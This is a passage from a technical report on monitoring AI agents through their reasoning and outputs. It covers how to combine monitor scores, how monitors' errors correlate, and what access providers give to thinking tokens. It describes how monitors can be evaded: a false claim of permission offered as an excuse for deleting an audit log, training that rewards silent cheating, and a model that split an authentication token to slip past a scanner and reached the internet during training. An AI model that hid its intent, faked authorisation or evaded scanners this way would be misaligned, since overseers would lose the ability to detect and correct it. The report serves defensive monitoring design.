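| Both | 10% | 83 |
| Weighted average, w = 0.58 | No separate alarms | 95 |

The "either" rule's advantage over the reasoning monitor falls from 10 catches to 3 because each monitor now needs a stricter threshold. The "both" rule improves from 40 catches to 83 because each monitor can use a much looser threshold when both must raise a flag.

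Giving the two monitors different thresholds improves the "both" rule further. If the output monitor flags 25% of innocent transcripts and the reasoning monitor flags 4%, the rule catches 88 of the bad transcripts. A staged system can do this by running the output monitor first and sending only the roughly 2,570 transcripts it flags, about a quarter of the total, to the reasoning monitor. The first threshold has to be lax because the reasoning monitor reads only what the output monitor flags. At its original threshold, the output monitor would miss half of the bad transcripts.

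The weighted average does best because it uses the size of each score. A transcript that falls slightly short of both thresholds doesn't trigger the "either" rule, but its two fairly high scores can still produce an average high enough to raise an alarm. The exact weight matters little here, as equal weights catch 94. The size of the gain in this example depends on the assumption of independence. *CoT Red-Handed* (Arnav, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, 2025) found that a weighted average of separate reasoning and action scores consistently outperformed either score alone.

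### When both monitors miss the same transcripts

If the transcripts that one monitor misses are also hard for the other, two monitors catch less than the calculation above suggests. Fanshawe and colleagues' review gives a formula for this. In this report's terms, the catch rate of the "either" rule is

a + b − ab − ρ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

where a and b are the two monitors' catch rates and ρ is the correlation between their alarms on bad transcripts. With a = 0.8 and b = 0.5, this comes to 0.9 − 0.2ρ. The correlation can't exceed 0.5 in this case. At that point, the reasoning monitor already catches everything that the output monitor does.

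The next table also applies the same correlation to innocent transcripts. Its last column shows how many bad transcripts the reasoning monitor would catch alone if its threshold were lowered until it had as many false alarms as the "either" rule, again assuming bell curves.

| Correlation | Either: caught / false alarms | Both: caught / false alarms | Reasoning alone, with as many false alarms as "either" |
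|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 / 197 | 40 / 1 | 87 |
| 0.25 | 85 / 173 | 45 / 25 | 85 |
| 0.5 | 80 / 148 | 50 / 50 | 84 |

When the two monitors' errors have a correlation of 0.25, adding the output monitor through the "either" rule is no better than relaxing the reasoning monitor's threshold, and at 0.5 it is worse. As *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains, when two tests are positively correlated, the second catches a smaller share of the cases the first one missed. Of the 20 bad transcripts the reasoning monitor misses, the output monitor finds 10 if the errors are independent, 5 at a correlation of 0.25 and none at 0.5.

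Correlation worsens the "both" rule's false-alarm rate more. An operator who assumed the two alarms were independent, and automatically shut down any agent that triggered both, would expect to stop one innocent agent. At a correlation of 0.5, the system would stop 50.

The weighted average also loses most of its advantage when the scores are correlated. If their correlation is 0.5 (which differs from a correlation of 0.5 between alarms), the best weighted average catches 83 at 99 false alarms, and an equally weighted average catches 80, no more than the reasoning monitor alone.

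*Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* gives two limits that hold whatever the correlation between the monitors. The false-alarm rate of the "either" rule can't exceed the sum of the monitors' separate false-alarm rates, which here means at most 198 false alarms. The catch rate of the "both" rule can't fall below the sum of their separate catch rates minus 1, which here means at least 30 catches. An operator can calculate these limits before collecting data on how the monitors overlap.

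### Why independence is unlikely

Some misbehaviour is harder to detect, whichever text a monitor reads. Suppose 50 of the bad transcripts are blatant and 50 are subtle. The reasoning monitor catches all of the blatant ones and 60% of the subtle ones, while the output monitor catches 80% and 20%. Their overall catch rates are still 80% and 50%. Even if their errors are independent within each group, the "either" rule catches only 84 transcripts, not the 90 it would catch if their errors were independent across all 100. Both monitors can also raise false alarms on the same transcripts, because a legitimate security test may look alarming in both the plan and the commands.

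The same model also writes both texts. It writes its output after its thinking tokens and partly from them, so a mistake or false account in the reasoning can carry over into the output. A model inclined to conceal something may leave it out of both. Young's counts show a related association, in which answers mentioned a hint far more often when the thinking tokens did.

The monitors may share weaknesses too, especially if they are copies of one model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas random choices would match one-third of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Answering exam questions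 isn't the same as judging transcripts, but the result gives little reason to expect that a second monitor from another company will make independent errors.

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) provides the closest evidence from monitoring itself. Two monitors checked for attempts to cheat the tests while a reasoning model trained on coding tasks. One read only the model's actions, and the other read its actions and reasoning. The actions-only monitor caught almost nothing that the other missed, so an "either" rule, which flags a case when at least one monitor does, would have caught almost nothing more than the second monitor alone. Some of this overlap was inevitable because both monitors read the actions, so the result doesn't show how much a reasoning-only monitor would overlap with an output-only one.

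A medical example from Fanshawe and colleagues shows how wrong an assumption of independence can be. A stool test for bowel cancer detected nine of ten cancers. If a repeat test had been independent of the first, the two together should have detected 99%. But the repeat missed the same cancer, so the "either" rule still detected only nine, and it added 48 false alarms among 1,299 people without cancer. Ten cancers are too few for a precise estimate, and repeating one test is an extreme case, closer to running the same monitor twice on the same text than to reading two texts.

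Adding more models doesn't necessarily help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one model was correct on 98.4% of questions, but the models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Correlated errors may not explain the whole gap between the vote and the best model, because a majority vote counts weak and strong models equally.

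To measure how much two monitors overlap, an operator needs to count the bad and innocent transcripts for each combination of alarms, as in the worked example. The monitors' separate catch rates aren't enough. Fanshawe and colleagues recommend publishing such counts for medical tests. A staged system doesn't produce them in normal use because many transcripts get only one reading, and estimates that ignore this are generally biased. The operator could fix this by giving a random sample of transcripts both readings and having people label them.

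### When an explanation makes an action look authorised

A single monitor that reads both the thinking and the output doesn't need to merge scores, and it can detect contradictions between the two texts that separate monitors can't. In the earlier example, o3 submitted different answers from the ones it had worked out. Separate monitors without an answer key could give both texts low scores, and no rule for combining scores can produce an alarm from two low ones.

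But reading the reasoning can also lead a monitor to dismiss a correct suspicion. Suppose a user asks an agent to free some space on a server, and the agent deletes the audit log, which records who has used the machine. A monitor that sees only the request and the command has good reason to flag the deletion, because nobody mentioned the log. Now suppose the monitor also reads this in the thinking tokens, "The audit log is the largest file, and the user has approved clearing out logs." The user never approved that. The monitor could check the claim against the request, but it may accept the claim because the claim connects the deletion to the task.

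Suppose the output monitor scores this transcript 0.9, the reasoning monitor scores it 0.3, and a monitor that reads everything also scores it 0.3. With a threshold of 0.5, that last monitor doesn't flag the transcript. The "either" rule does, and so does an equally weighted average of the two separate scores (0.6). Separate scoring works better here because the output monitor scores the output without seeing the excuse in the reasoning.

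The model may have misread the request and believed it had permission. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* recommends that developers include a scenario with biased reasoning when they compare monitors, which would show how often explanations like this one mislead a monitor.

Research published in 2026 found that monitors shown less of a transcript often did better than monitors shown all of it. Guan and colleagues, by contrast, found that monitors that read everything generally did best, but they compared these with monitors that read a single text, not with an average of separate scores. The results may differ because the monitors had different abilities and the tests involved different kinds of misbehaviour. A stronger monitor is probably more likely to check a claim of permission against the prompt, so an operator should repeat the comparison whenever the monitor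 changes.

### Letting the reasoning raise suspicion but never lower it

An operator who worries about misleading explanations can adopt a one-sided rule, under which the reasoning may add an alarm but may not cancel one. The output monitor first scores the transcript without seeing the thinking tokens. A second monitor then reads the reasoning, and the system raises an alarm if

o ≥ t₁ or c ≥ t₂

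where o is the output-only score, c is the score from the monitor that reads the reasoning, and t₁ and t₂ are their thresholds. This is the "either" rule, but the second monitor may read the whole transcript, which lets it look for contradictions as well. The operator needs two separate scores. Simply telling one monitor not to let the reasoning reassure it may not work, because it has already read the excuse.

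The choice of rule affects what a model has to do to escape detection. Under the "both" rule, innocent-looking reasoning prevents an alarm, whatever the output contains. A staged system has the same weakness if it uses the reasoning to confirm alarms from the output. Under the one-sided rule, the output has to look innocent too.

The drawback of the one-sided rule is that truthful reasoning can't clear an innocent transcript either. In the worked example with independent errors, the output monitor flags 108 transcripts that the reasoning monitor passes, and 98 of them are innocent. The likelihood-ratio rule would treat the lack of a flag from the reasoning monitor as evidence of innocence and cut the odds that a transcript is bad to a fifth of what they were. The one-sided rule discards that evidence, so reviewers have to read all 108 transcripts to find the 10 bad ones.

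If the operator can tolerate at most 99 false alarms in total, the one-sided rule catches 83 bad transcripts and the weighted average catches 95. But if the reasoning in every bad transcript came to look exactly like the reasoning in innocent ones, the average would catch only 17 with the same weights and thresholds, and the one-sided rule would catch about 40. If explanations pushed the reasoning scores of bad transcripts even lower, the average would catch fewer still, but the one-sided rule would still catch the transcripts it flags based on their output.

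On these figures, the one-sided rule catches more bad transcripts than averaging does once about a third of them have innocent-looking reasoning. An operator can't estimate that share from past alarms alone, because a system that relies on the reasoning tends to miss those transcripts. Tests with planted misbehaviour can help if some of the planted cases include a convincing excuse.

The one-sided rule also handles missing thinking tokens better, because the output score still works without them. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* keeps action-only monitoring as its main setting partly for this reason, and treats the reasoning as a useful supplement when a trustworthy trace is available. A weighted average needs a separate threshold for transcripts without thinking tokens. If the system entered a reasoning score of zero instead, they would look safer than transcripts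 with ordinary, innocent reasoning.

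## Who can read the thinking tokens

A hybrid monitor needs the thinking tokens, but most customers of the leading closed models can't read them. A closed model runs only on computers that its developer or the developer's partners control, so the developer decides how much of the reasoning to show customers.

### Levels of access

| Level | What the customer receives | What a monitor can do with it |
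|---|---|---|
| Full text | Every thinking token, in readable form | Score it and compare it with the output |
| Summary | A shorter account written by a model | Act on an admission, but learn little from the absence of one |
| Encrypted block | The reasoning as an unreadable string | Nothing, unless the provider decrypts it |
| Token count | The number of thinking tokens | Notice unusually long thinking |
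| Nothing | Only the visible output | Monitor the output alone |

Customers often get several of these at once, such as a summary, an encrypted block and a token count.

Providers send customers encrypted blocks of reasoning because agents work in stages. When an agent needs to run a command, the model stops, and the customer's software runs the command and sends the result to the model in a new request. To continue, the model needs the reasoning it wrote before the command. If the provider doesn't store the conversation, the customer's software has to send that reasoning back too, so the provider encrypts it first to keep the customer from reading it. According to Google Cloud's *Thought signatures*, customers of Gemini 3 models must return these blocks even when the model does minimal thinking.

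A thinking-token count alone is weak evidence of what a model was doing. Google's *Gemini thinking* includes a sample response in which a model uses 297 thinking tokens and 171 output tokens to solve a logic puzzle about who lives in which house. An agent that used 20,000 thinking tokens before renaming a file might deserve a closer look, but it might only have been unsure which file to rename.

### What the main providers return

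The next table gives the terms for customers who call a model from their own software, through an interface known as an API.

| Provider | Readable by default | Readable on request | How the model gets its earlier reasoning back |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Nothing | Summary | OpenAI stores it, or the customer returns an encrypted block |
| Anthropic, recent models | Nothing | Summary, or progress updates only | The customer returns an encrypted block |
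| Google | Nothing | Summary | Google stores it, or the customer returns an encrypted block |
| DeepSeek | Full text | Full text | The customer returns the readable text |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google charge for every thinking token, including those the customer never sees.

OpenAI does not expose its models' raw reasoning, according to its guide to reasoning models, which covers models up to GPT-6.2 Astra. Customers can request a summary, although they may first have to complete verification for the latest models. Even a summary can contain intentions that the answer doesn't reveal. In OpenAI's example, the model answers a question about the capital of France in one short sentence, but the summary also describes a plan to add a hint of the city's charm and then keep the answer brief.

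Requesting a reasoning summary doesn't always produce one. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, someone apparently on OpenAI's staff confirmed that summaries were sometimes missing for o3 and o3-pro, particularly when the request included tools. OpenAI had already improved summaries for GPT-5 models and planned to do the same for the older models. These omissions are a particular problem for monitoring because an agent with tools can do more damage than a chatbot.

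According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no display setting returns the raw chain of thought. On recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Fable 5.2, the thinking field is empty unless the customer asks for a summary. A separate model writes the summary, and the model that did the thinking never receives it. A monitor that reads summaries will therefore miss incriminating reasoning if the first model doesn't write it down or the second leaves it out. Anthropic may also return parts of the reasoning only in encrypted form for safety reasons, and those could be the parts a safety monitor most needs.

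Some Claude models also write progress updates, short notes between tool calls for the person watching the agent. A note might report that the agent has found a bug and is about to edit a file. Because a model writes these notes for a reader, they resemble visible output more than thinking tokens, and the model may be just as guarded in them. A customer who switches on summaries receives the notes and the summarised reasoning in the same format and can't tell them apart. That makes it harder for an evaluator to work out how much the summarised reasoning contributes to detection.

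Google's customers receive only the final output unless they switch on thought summaries, and even then a simple request may not produce one. On its *Thinking* page, Google Cloud first tells users of its Agent Studio console that they can view "the full thinking process", but later describes the text in the console as a summary. The sample summary includes lines such as "My gut tells me to try factoring" and could easily pass for the original reasoning. An evaluator therefore can't rely on style to judge whether a text is raw reasoning, and should check the provider's terms.

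In DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, the API returns the chain of thought as readable text in a field beside the answer. If a request includes tools, the customer must send this text back in later requests, or the API returns an error. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026), which runs to 13 November 2026, lists no withdrawal of the text. The French developer Mistral also returns a full block of thinking before the answer for two of its models when the customer sets reasoning effort to high.

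### How access to Claude's reasoning narrowed

Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking output, but Claude 4 models return a summary and include the full text only in encrypted form (AWS, *Differences in thinking across model versions*, 2026).

Anthropic then narrowed access further. Up to Claude Opus 4.6, the first few lines of the thinking output were more detailed than the rest, which Anthropic says helped customers refine their prompts. Claude Mythos Preview has no detailed opening, and according to Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking*, its API omits even the summary by default. Opus 4.7 and later models have the same default.

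The new default could disable a monitor without anyone noticing. Suppose a business runs an agent on Opus 4.6 with thinking switched on, and its monitor reads the summaries. If the business upgrades to Opus 4.7 by changing only the model's name, the monitor will receive empty text. If the monitor scores empty text as harmless, suspicious reasoning will seem to disappear after the upgrade, even if the agent behaves as before. The monitor should instead record the reasoning as missing, and alert the operator if missing reasoning suddenly becomes common.

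Individual users have run into the same default. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna describes opening the session logs that Anthropic's coding agent saves on a user's computer and finding a 600-character encrypted string but no reasoning. McCanna understood Anthropic's documentation to mean that customers need an enterprise agreement to get the full text. Anthropic's current statement concerns display settings, so it doesn't rule out such agreements.

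Asking the model to write its reasoning in the answer has become less dependable too. Anthropic warns that several recent models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, may refuse requests for their internal reasoning in the response. The API labels these refusals "reasoning_extraction". Elicited reasoning was already a poor substitute for thinking tokens when a model was concealing something. Evaluators who use it must now also count refusals separately, because dropping those runs could change which cases the monitor reads.

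Rules on reusing encrypted reasoning also complicate experiments that edit a transcript. To find out what influenced an agent, an evaluator might change an earlier tool result and let the agent continue from there. On GPT-6.2 and later models, OpenAI removes any encrypted reasoning that comes after such an edit. On its newest models, Anthropic may reject the request. If the agent does continue, it lacks some of its earlier reasoning, so a change in its behaviour could come from the edit or from the missing reasoning. Where the API allows it, a control run that removes the same reasoning but leaves the tool result unchanged would help separate the two effects.

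### Open-weight models

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can read everything it writes. vLLM is a popular program for running such models, and its guide *DeepSeek V4 Pro* gives the settings for using DeepSeek's model on a private server with thinking switched on. The operator can save the reasoning, score it before the agent acts, or edit it and see what the model does next. No provider can withdraw that access, because the operator already has the weights.

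OpenAI has also released open-weight models. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* says that people who deploy these models get the raw chain of thought for analysis and safety research, but should not show it to end users. The models can also call tools partway through their reasoning, so software that discards the whole thinking channel before monitoring could discard some of the agent's actions. An output-only monitor should still receive those calls, because they take effect whichever channel they appear in.

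Whoever runs an open-weight model can read its thinking tokens, but the person using it is often someone else. A company could build a public chatbot on such a model and show its users only the answers.

This difference in access has shaped the research. Young's study of hints used only open-weight models, and Guan and colleagues left out several closed models that return only summaries. As a result, outsiders know most about the raw reasoning of models that anyone can download. Those findings may not apply to closed models, whose developers may have trained them differently.

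### What each party can build

A developer can build any of the designs described so far for its own models. It can read the raw text during training, testing and use, and it can compare how well a monitor performs on raw text and on summaries. Customer agreements may limit what it keeps, as with the Zero Data Retention arrangement that some of OpenAI's customers have. If a developer doesn't store the traffic, it would have to run the monitor while the model is working.

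A business customer of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google can build a strong output-only monitor, because its own software runs the agent's commands and can record every one. It can add summaries under the one-sided rule, so that they can raise the monitor's suspicion but never lower it. The business might also keep the encrypted blocks, which its own monitor can't use, so that it could ask the provider to decrypt them after a serious incident.

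Outside evaluators have the same access as any other customer unless they negotiate more. They can measure how well a monitor detects a closed model's misbehavior from its actions and how much the summaries of its thinking help, but they can't measure what the summaries leave out, because that requires comparing them with the full thinking tokens.

End users have the least access to the thinking tokens. Someone using a business's chatbot sees whatever reasoning the business passes on, and the business may have only a summary. The user can still read the answer and inspect any files the agent changed. People who want to see how a model reasoned about their own requests could use a service that displays DeepSeek's reasoning or run an open-weight model themselves.

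A provider could run a monitor on the raw reasoning and return only a suspicion score, which would give customers some of the benefit of the reasoning without releasing it. A score between 0 and 1 with two decimal places has 101 possible values, so it carries less than seven bits of information, far too little to convey pages of reasoning. But if customers could write the monitor's instructions, they could slowly recover the text by asking many narrow questions about it. To prevent this, the provider would have to approve the instructions or limit the number of questions. Customers would also have to trust a score they couldn't check.

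### Why providers hide the text

Providers want to stop rivals from copying their models through distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. Detailed reasoning is especially useful for this. OpenAI removes encrypted reasoning when a customer switches to another model family, a less capable model or another organisation, and calls this "one of our safeguards against distillation". DeepSeek took the opposite approach with an earlier model, deepseek-reasoner. Its guide to the model said that access to the chain of thought let users "view, display, and distill it".

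A provider has a good reason not to show thinking tokens to every account holder, since a rival can open an account and train its own model on them. That reason is weaker for an auditor who has signed a contract not to train on the tokens and whose access the provider can cut off.

The content of the reasoning is another concern. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives safety as the reason that users see only summaries. OpenAI's gpt-oss guide warns that raw reasoning may contain harmful material or reveal instructions that the business wanted to keep private. One example of harmful material is the reasoning of the model that described how to smuggle mace and then refused to help.

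These are reasons to keep the text from end users, and they apply less to a monitor that nobody outside the business can see. In its advice on gpt-oss, OpenAI already assumes that a business can read the raw reasoning without showing it to users. OpenAI could reply that the reasoning of its strongest closed models contains more dangerous detail. It also can't hide the reasoning of gpt-oss, because it has published the model's weights.

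Providers also say that hiding the text lets the model reason more freely. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Extended thinking* said its arrangements aimed to let Claude work "with minimal internal restrictions" while maintaining Anthropic's safety standards. OpenAI went further with o1-preview, hiding the thinking tokens so that it could leave them untrained and therefore worth monitoring.

If millions of people read a model's thinking, its developer will probably want that thinking to look respectable. Training it to look that way could teach the model to leave out what a monitor needs, so hiding the thinking from the public might help the few people who can still read it. DeepSeek's R1 fits this worry, because DeepSeek published the model's reasoning and also rewarded it directly in training. But one case doesn't show that publication causes such training, and a developer can train hidden reasoning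 just as easily. Customers who can't see the reasoning have to trust the developer if it says it hasn't trained it.

This reason, like the fear of copying, applies less to auditors. They are a small group who expect to find ugly reasoning and would object if it disappeared, so they put little pressure on a developer to clean it up.

### The case for letting auditors and customers read it

*Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, a post in the newsletter Asimov's Addendum, argues for giving different readers different levels of access. Businesses that use AI in critical applications would get full reasoning, safety researchers enough data to test their methods, and regulators of high-risk systems decision processes they could audit. The post points out that lawyers, doctors and software companies already act on these models' output, and that outsiders cannot check whether a summary is faithful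 to the original reasoning. Its description of Anthropic as the most open of the leading companies no longer holds, because Anthropic now returns only summaries.

A doctor who read a model's full reasoning still couldn't be certain why it recommended a treatment, because the written reasoning may not reflect what produced the answer. According to the post, the evidence on this is mixed. But the doctor could find a misread test result or an invented fact that the final answer didn't mention.

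Checking the summaries is a more modest use of access, and I think nothing in the providers' reasons rules it out if an auditor does it under contract. Suppose an auditor reads a random sample of raw traces and finds 60 that contain an explicit admission of cheating. If 45 of the matching summaries keep the admission, the summariser preserves about 75% of such admissions, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. Every customer could then interpret a clean summary better without needing the raw text. The provider would have to repeat the check whenever it changed the summariser.

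Customers also have reason to care who can read the reasoning, because an agent that works with passwords or medical records may repeat them there. A customer can't search an encrypted block for this data before sharing a log, so the safest course is to remove the blocks first. In August 2026, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues showed in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* that outsiders could recover encrypted reasoning. They notified the affected providers before publication, after which the attacks stopped working.

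In the same post, Panfilov and colleagues argue that people who study the safety of deployed models usually lack access to the thinking tokens. They think wider access would bring a broader community into alignment research and make oversight less dependent on a few people inside the companies. They leave open whether providers should encrypt reasoning at all.

Releasing raw reasoning to every researcher who asks would be close to publishing it, and would raise the same worries about copying and about pressure to clean up the text. Giving access only to selected evaluators avoids most of these problems, but it lets the provider influence who examines its models, and evaluators who hope to keep their access may be reluctant to publish embarrassing results. An independent body could choose the evaluators instead, and the provider could object only on stated grounds, such as a link to a competitor.

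### Access by agreement

For its evaluation, METR worked with OpenAI, which gave it access to reasoning traces from some of its models, including GPT-5's raw reasoning. METR needed this access to measure the 28-point gain in catch rate from reading that reasoning.

As a condition of the agreement, METR used only OpenAI models to monitor the GPT-5 runs that included reasoning. OpenAI requested this, but METR doesn't say why. OpenAI may have wanted to keep METR from sending GPT-5's raw reasoning to another company's servers, but that wouldn't explain excluding other developers' open-weight models, which METR could have run on its own computers.

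Because of this condition, the results can't show whether another company's monitor would have caught more. Models from the same company tend to make the same mistakes, as Kim and colleagues found with exam questions, so an OpenAI monitor may accept the kind of excuse that an OpenAI agent tends to write. Or it may be unusually good at spotting one. To find out, METR would have to run monitors from several developers on the same transcripts.

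A promise of "access to the model" is therefore too vague. The agreement needs to specify whether the evaluator gets raw reasoning or summaries, whether access covers models still in training or only finished ones, and which monitors may read the text and on which tasks. Permission to quote also matters, because an evaluator who can publish only a catch rate can't show readers an admission that a summary left out.

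## The costs of reading the reasoning, and how deployed monitors divide the work

An operator with access to the thinking tokens still has to pay for a monitor to read them, wait for its verdict and protect any secrets in the stored text. A developer also has to keep the verdicts out of training, or the model may learn to leave out what the monitor looks for. Among deployed monitors, OpenAI's read its agents' reasoning, while the classifier in Anthropic's coding agent does not.

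### The price of one request

Suppose a model writes 4,500 thinking tokens and a 300-token answer. The monitor also reads the user's request and its own instructions, which total 1,200 tokens, and writes a 100-token verdict. List prices vary between models and change often, so the table uses round figures of $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million tokens written.

| Design | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost per million requests |
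|---|---|---|---|
| Output only | 1,500 | 100 | $2,000 |
| Output and thinking tokens | 6,000 | 100 | $6,500 |
| Staged, with a full reading for a quarter of requests | 3,000 on average | 125 on average | $3,625 |

Full reading costs 3.25 times as much as output-only reading, and that ratio doesn't change if both prices rise or fall by the same proportion. Staged reading costs 44% less than full reading here, and it stays cheaper as long as the first monitor passes on fewer than about 69% of requests.

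The cost gap between reading only the output and reading everything narrows if the monitor reasons before giving a verdict. If it uses 1,000 thinking tokens per request, monitoring a million requests costs $7,000 when it reads only the output and $11,500, or 64% more, when it reads everything. At the same prices, generating the monitored model's 4,800 tokens per request would cost $24,000 per million requests. A monitor that reads everything and gives a short verdict without reasoning first adds about 27% to that, or less if it is a cheaper model.

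Agents can cost far more to monitor because they take many steps. If an agent writes 4,800 tokens at each of 50 steps, a monitor that reads each step once reads 240,000 tokens. A monitor that rereads everything from the beginning after every step reads 6.12 million, or about 25 times as many. Discounts for repeated text or less frequent checks would reduce the difference in cost.

A developer may also spend more to get reasoning that is easier to monitor, by using a smaller model at higher effort. OpenAI calls this extra cost a "monitorability tax". It also found that asking a model follow-up questions and monitoring the reasoning behind its replies can improve monitoring, though each question requires another response.

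### The labour of reviewing false alarms

Human review can cost more than the monitor. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of a million innocent requests, reviewers have 10,000 transcripts to read. At five minutes each, that takes 833 hours and costs $50,000 at $60 an hour, compared with $6,500 to run the monitor on all the requests.

In this example, each false alarm costs $5 to review, and full reading costs $4,500 more than output-only reading. Full reading therefore pays for itself if it prevents 900 false alarms per million requests, a reduction of 0.09 percentage points in the false-alarm rate, even if it catches nothing extra. But it could instead increase review costs if the thinking tokens contain many alarming but harmless ideas, such as plans the model considered and rejected.

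Searching a long trace for the suspicious passage adds to review time, so a monitor that quotes the passage accurately could save more money than one that is slightly cheaper per token. Operators can also have another model investigate flagged transcripts first, as OpenAI does, but that model may dismiss some real incidents.

### Blocking an action or checking it afterwards

A monitor can check each action before the agent takes it, or let the agent continue and check its work later. Only the first approach lets an operator block a harmful action or replace it with a safer one.

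If each check takes two seconds, an agent that takes 200 actions spends almost seven minutes waiting. False alarms also interrupt honest work. Checking after the agent acts avoids both problems, but the agent may already have deleted a file or sent a message by the time anyone sees the alert.

An incident at OpenAI in September 2026 gives some idea of the delay. During training, a model exploited a faulty network setting to reach the live internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a human responder began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI has since introduced Control Room, a central service that can stop research jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that a model's output can continue for up to 35 seconds after an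 instruction to stop the job.

Together, these delays total up to 18 minutes and 35 seconds, even if the responder decides at once. An agent that acts every 10 seconds could take about 110 actions in that time. This delay may be acceptable in a sandbox, which restricts what the agent can reach, but not for an agent that can make bank transfers. An operator could block payments, deletions and publication until a monitor approves them, and check everything else later.

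The operator also has to decide what happens if the safeguard breaks. Raj reports that Control Room "fails closed", meaning that research jobs can't get any model output when the service is unavailable. This is safer than letting the jobs run unsupervised, but a fault in one service can then stop all of them. The operator faces the same choice when a blocking monitor crashes or receives a transcript too long for it to read.

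### Secrets in stored reasoning

In the example above, the thinking tokens make up 94% of the response, so a log that includes them is 16 times as large as one that stores only the answer. The log may also become more sensitive, because an agent can repeat passwords and medical details in its thinking tokens. If the monitor runs on another company's computers, that company also receives the thinking tokens.

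Software can search traces for passwords and account numbers before storing them, but it may miss some. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar scanner failure. A model asked to solve a problem discovered that other systems had submitted successful private solutions, and it tried to retrieve them. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an authentication token, a string that works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and reassembled them when the program ran, so the scanner never processed the whole token. A filter that searches stored reasoning for complete passwords could miss such fragments, even if the model had split the password for an innocent reason.

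An operator could better protect privacy by storing only the monitor's score and a short quotation, and deleting everything else after a few days. But investigators may need the earlier steps to understand an alert, and researchers need old transcripts to test new monitors. OpenAI was able to replay an earlier break-in against its new safeguards only because it had a record of what the agents did. A reasonable compromise is to keep flagged traces longer, limit who can open them, and quickly delete all but a small random sample of unflagged traces. The operator needs that sample because flagged traces alone can't show what the monitor missed.

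### Why a monitor's verdict should not become a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely. If a monitor finds a plan to cheat in the thinking tokens, the obvious response is to lower the score. The model can then avoid the penalty either by no longer cheating or by cheating without writing about it.

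Suppose honest code passes the tests 40% of the time, and code written to special-case the tests passes every time. The grader gives 1 point for passing and takes away 1 point if the thinking tokens mention special-casing. Honest attempts then earn 0.4 points on average, attempts that cheat and mention it earn 0, and attempts that cheat without mentioning it earn 1, so training favours silent cheating. If the grader could also detect special-casing in the code and take away the point, silent cheating would earn 0 and training would favour honest attempts. Penalising the reasoning is therefore most dangerous when the output monitor is weak, which is also when the operator most needs the reasoning.

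OpenAI reported in 2025 that when it applied strong supervision directly to the thinking tokens, models could learn to hide their intent and continue to misbehave. Removing every flagged attempt and training on the rest could have a similar effect, because cheating the model hadn't mentioned would pass the filter more often than cheating it had.

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes an ongoing commitment not to apply optimisation pressure directly to the chains of thought of its frontier reasoning models, so no reward should depend on what the thinking tokens contain. Monitoring without such a reward seems much less risky. OpenAI gave 13 models instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters, and none of the frontier models complied more than 15.4% of the time. Telling models that someone was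 monitoring them raised compliance only slightly. Following these instructions is a proxy for a real attempt to hide something, so the results show only that current models have trouble changing their reasoning on request.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both accidentally let graders read models' reasoning during training. According to *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, Anthropic exposed the reasoning to graders in 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood was reviewing OpenAI's report on a similar mistake. OpenAI had built a system that automatically detects when graders can read reasoning, ran it on past training runs and found that several recent models were affected. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts.

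OpenAI concluded that the mistake probably did little harm. Graders gave similar scores with and without access to the reasoning, and the models' monitorability scores stayed about the same during the affected training. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on its monitorability score, but it did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Redwood mostly agreed, and judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the models. It still worried about rare statements that average scores could miss. Suppose a model mentions a desire for power in 0.1% of the attempts that the affected grader scores, and the grader marks down only those attempts. The model could learn to stop mentioning this desire without visibly changing its overall monitorability. Redwood tentatively estimated a 3% chance that training had suppressed statements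 like this.

In that scenario, the penalised statements would make up 0.0015% of all attempts (0.1% of 1.5%). Redwood's review gives a figure ten times as high, apparently because of an arithmetic slip. Even the lower figure isn't obviously negligible. Redwood guesses that the whole training run might have involved ten trillion tokens, and 0.0015% of that is 150 million. In OpenAI's experiments, various amounts of training did not change several properties of the reasoning, and all but one of the experiments put more samples under pressure than the training of any released model did. But OpenAI measured other properties, such as how confident the reasoning sounded, and a habit of mentioning bad motives might change faster.

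Even if the scenario were true, Redwood expects the thinking tokens would probably still reveal an attempt to do damage. But OpenAI would have lost early evidence that the model had bad goals. That loss matters more when researchers are deciding whether to trust a model than when a monitor is checking for a particular harmful action.

Keeping graders away from the reasoning doesn't entirely remove the problem. Redwood points out that rewarding the output can also change how a model reasons, and that a new model may inherit uninformative reasoning if developers train it on text from an older one. Redwood thinks either effect could plausibly matter more than the small amount of accidental grading of the reasoning.

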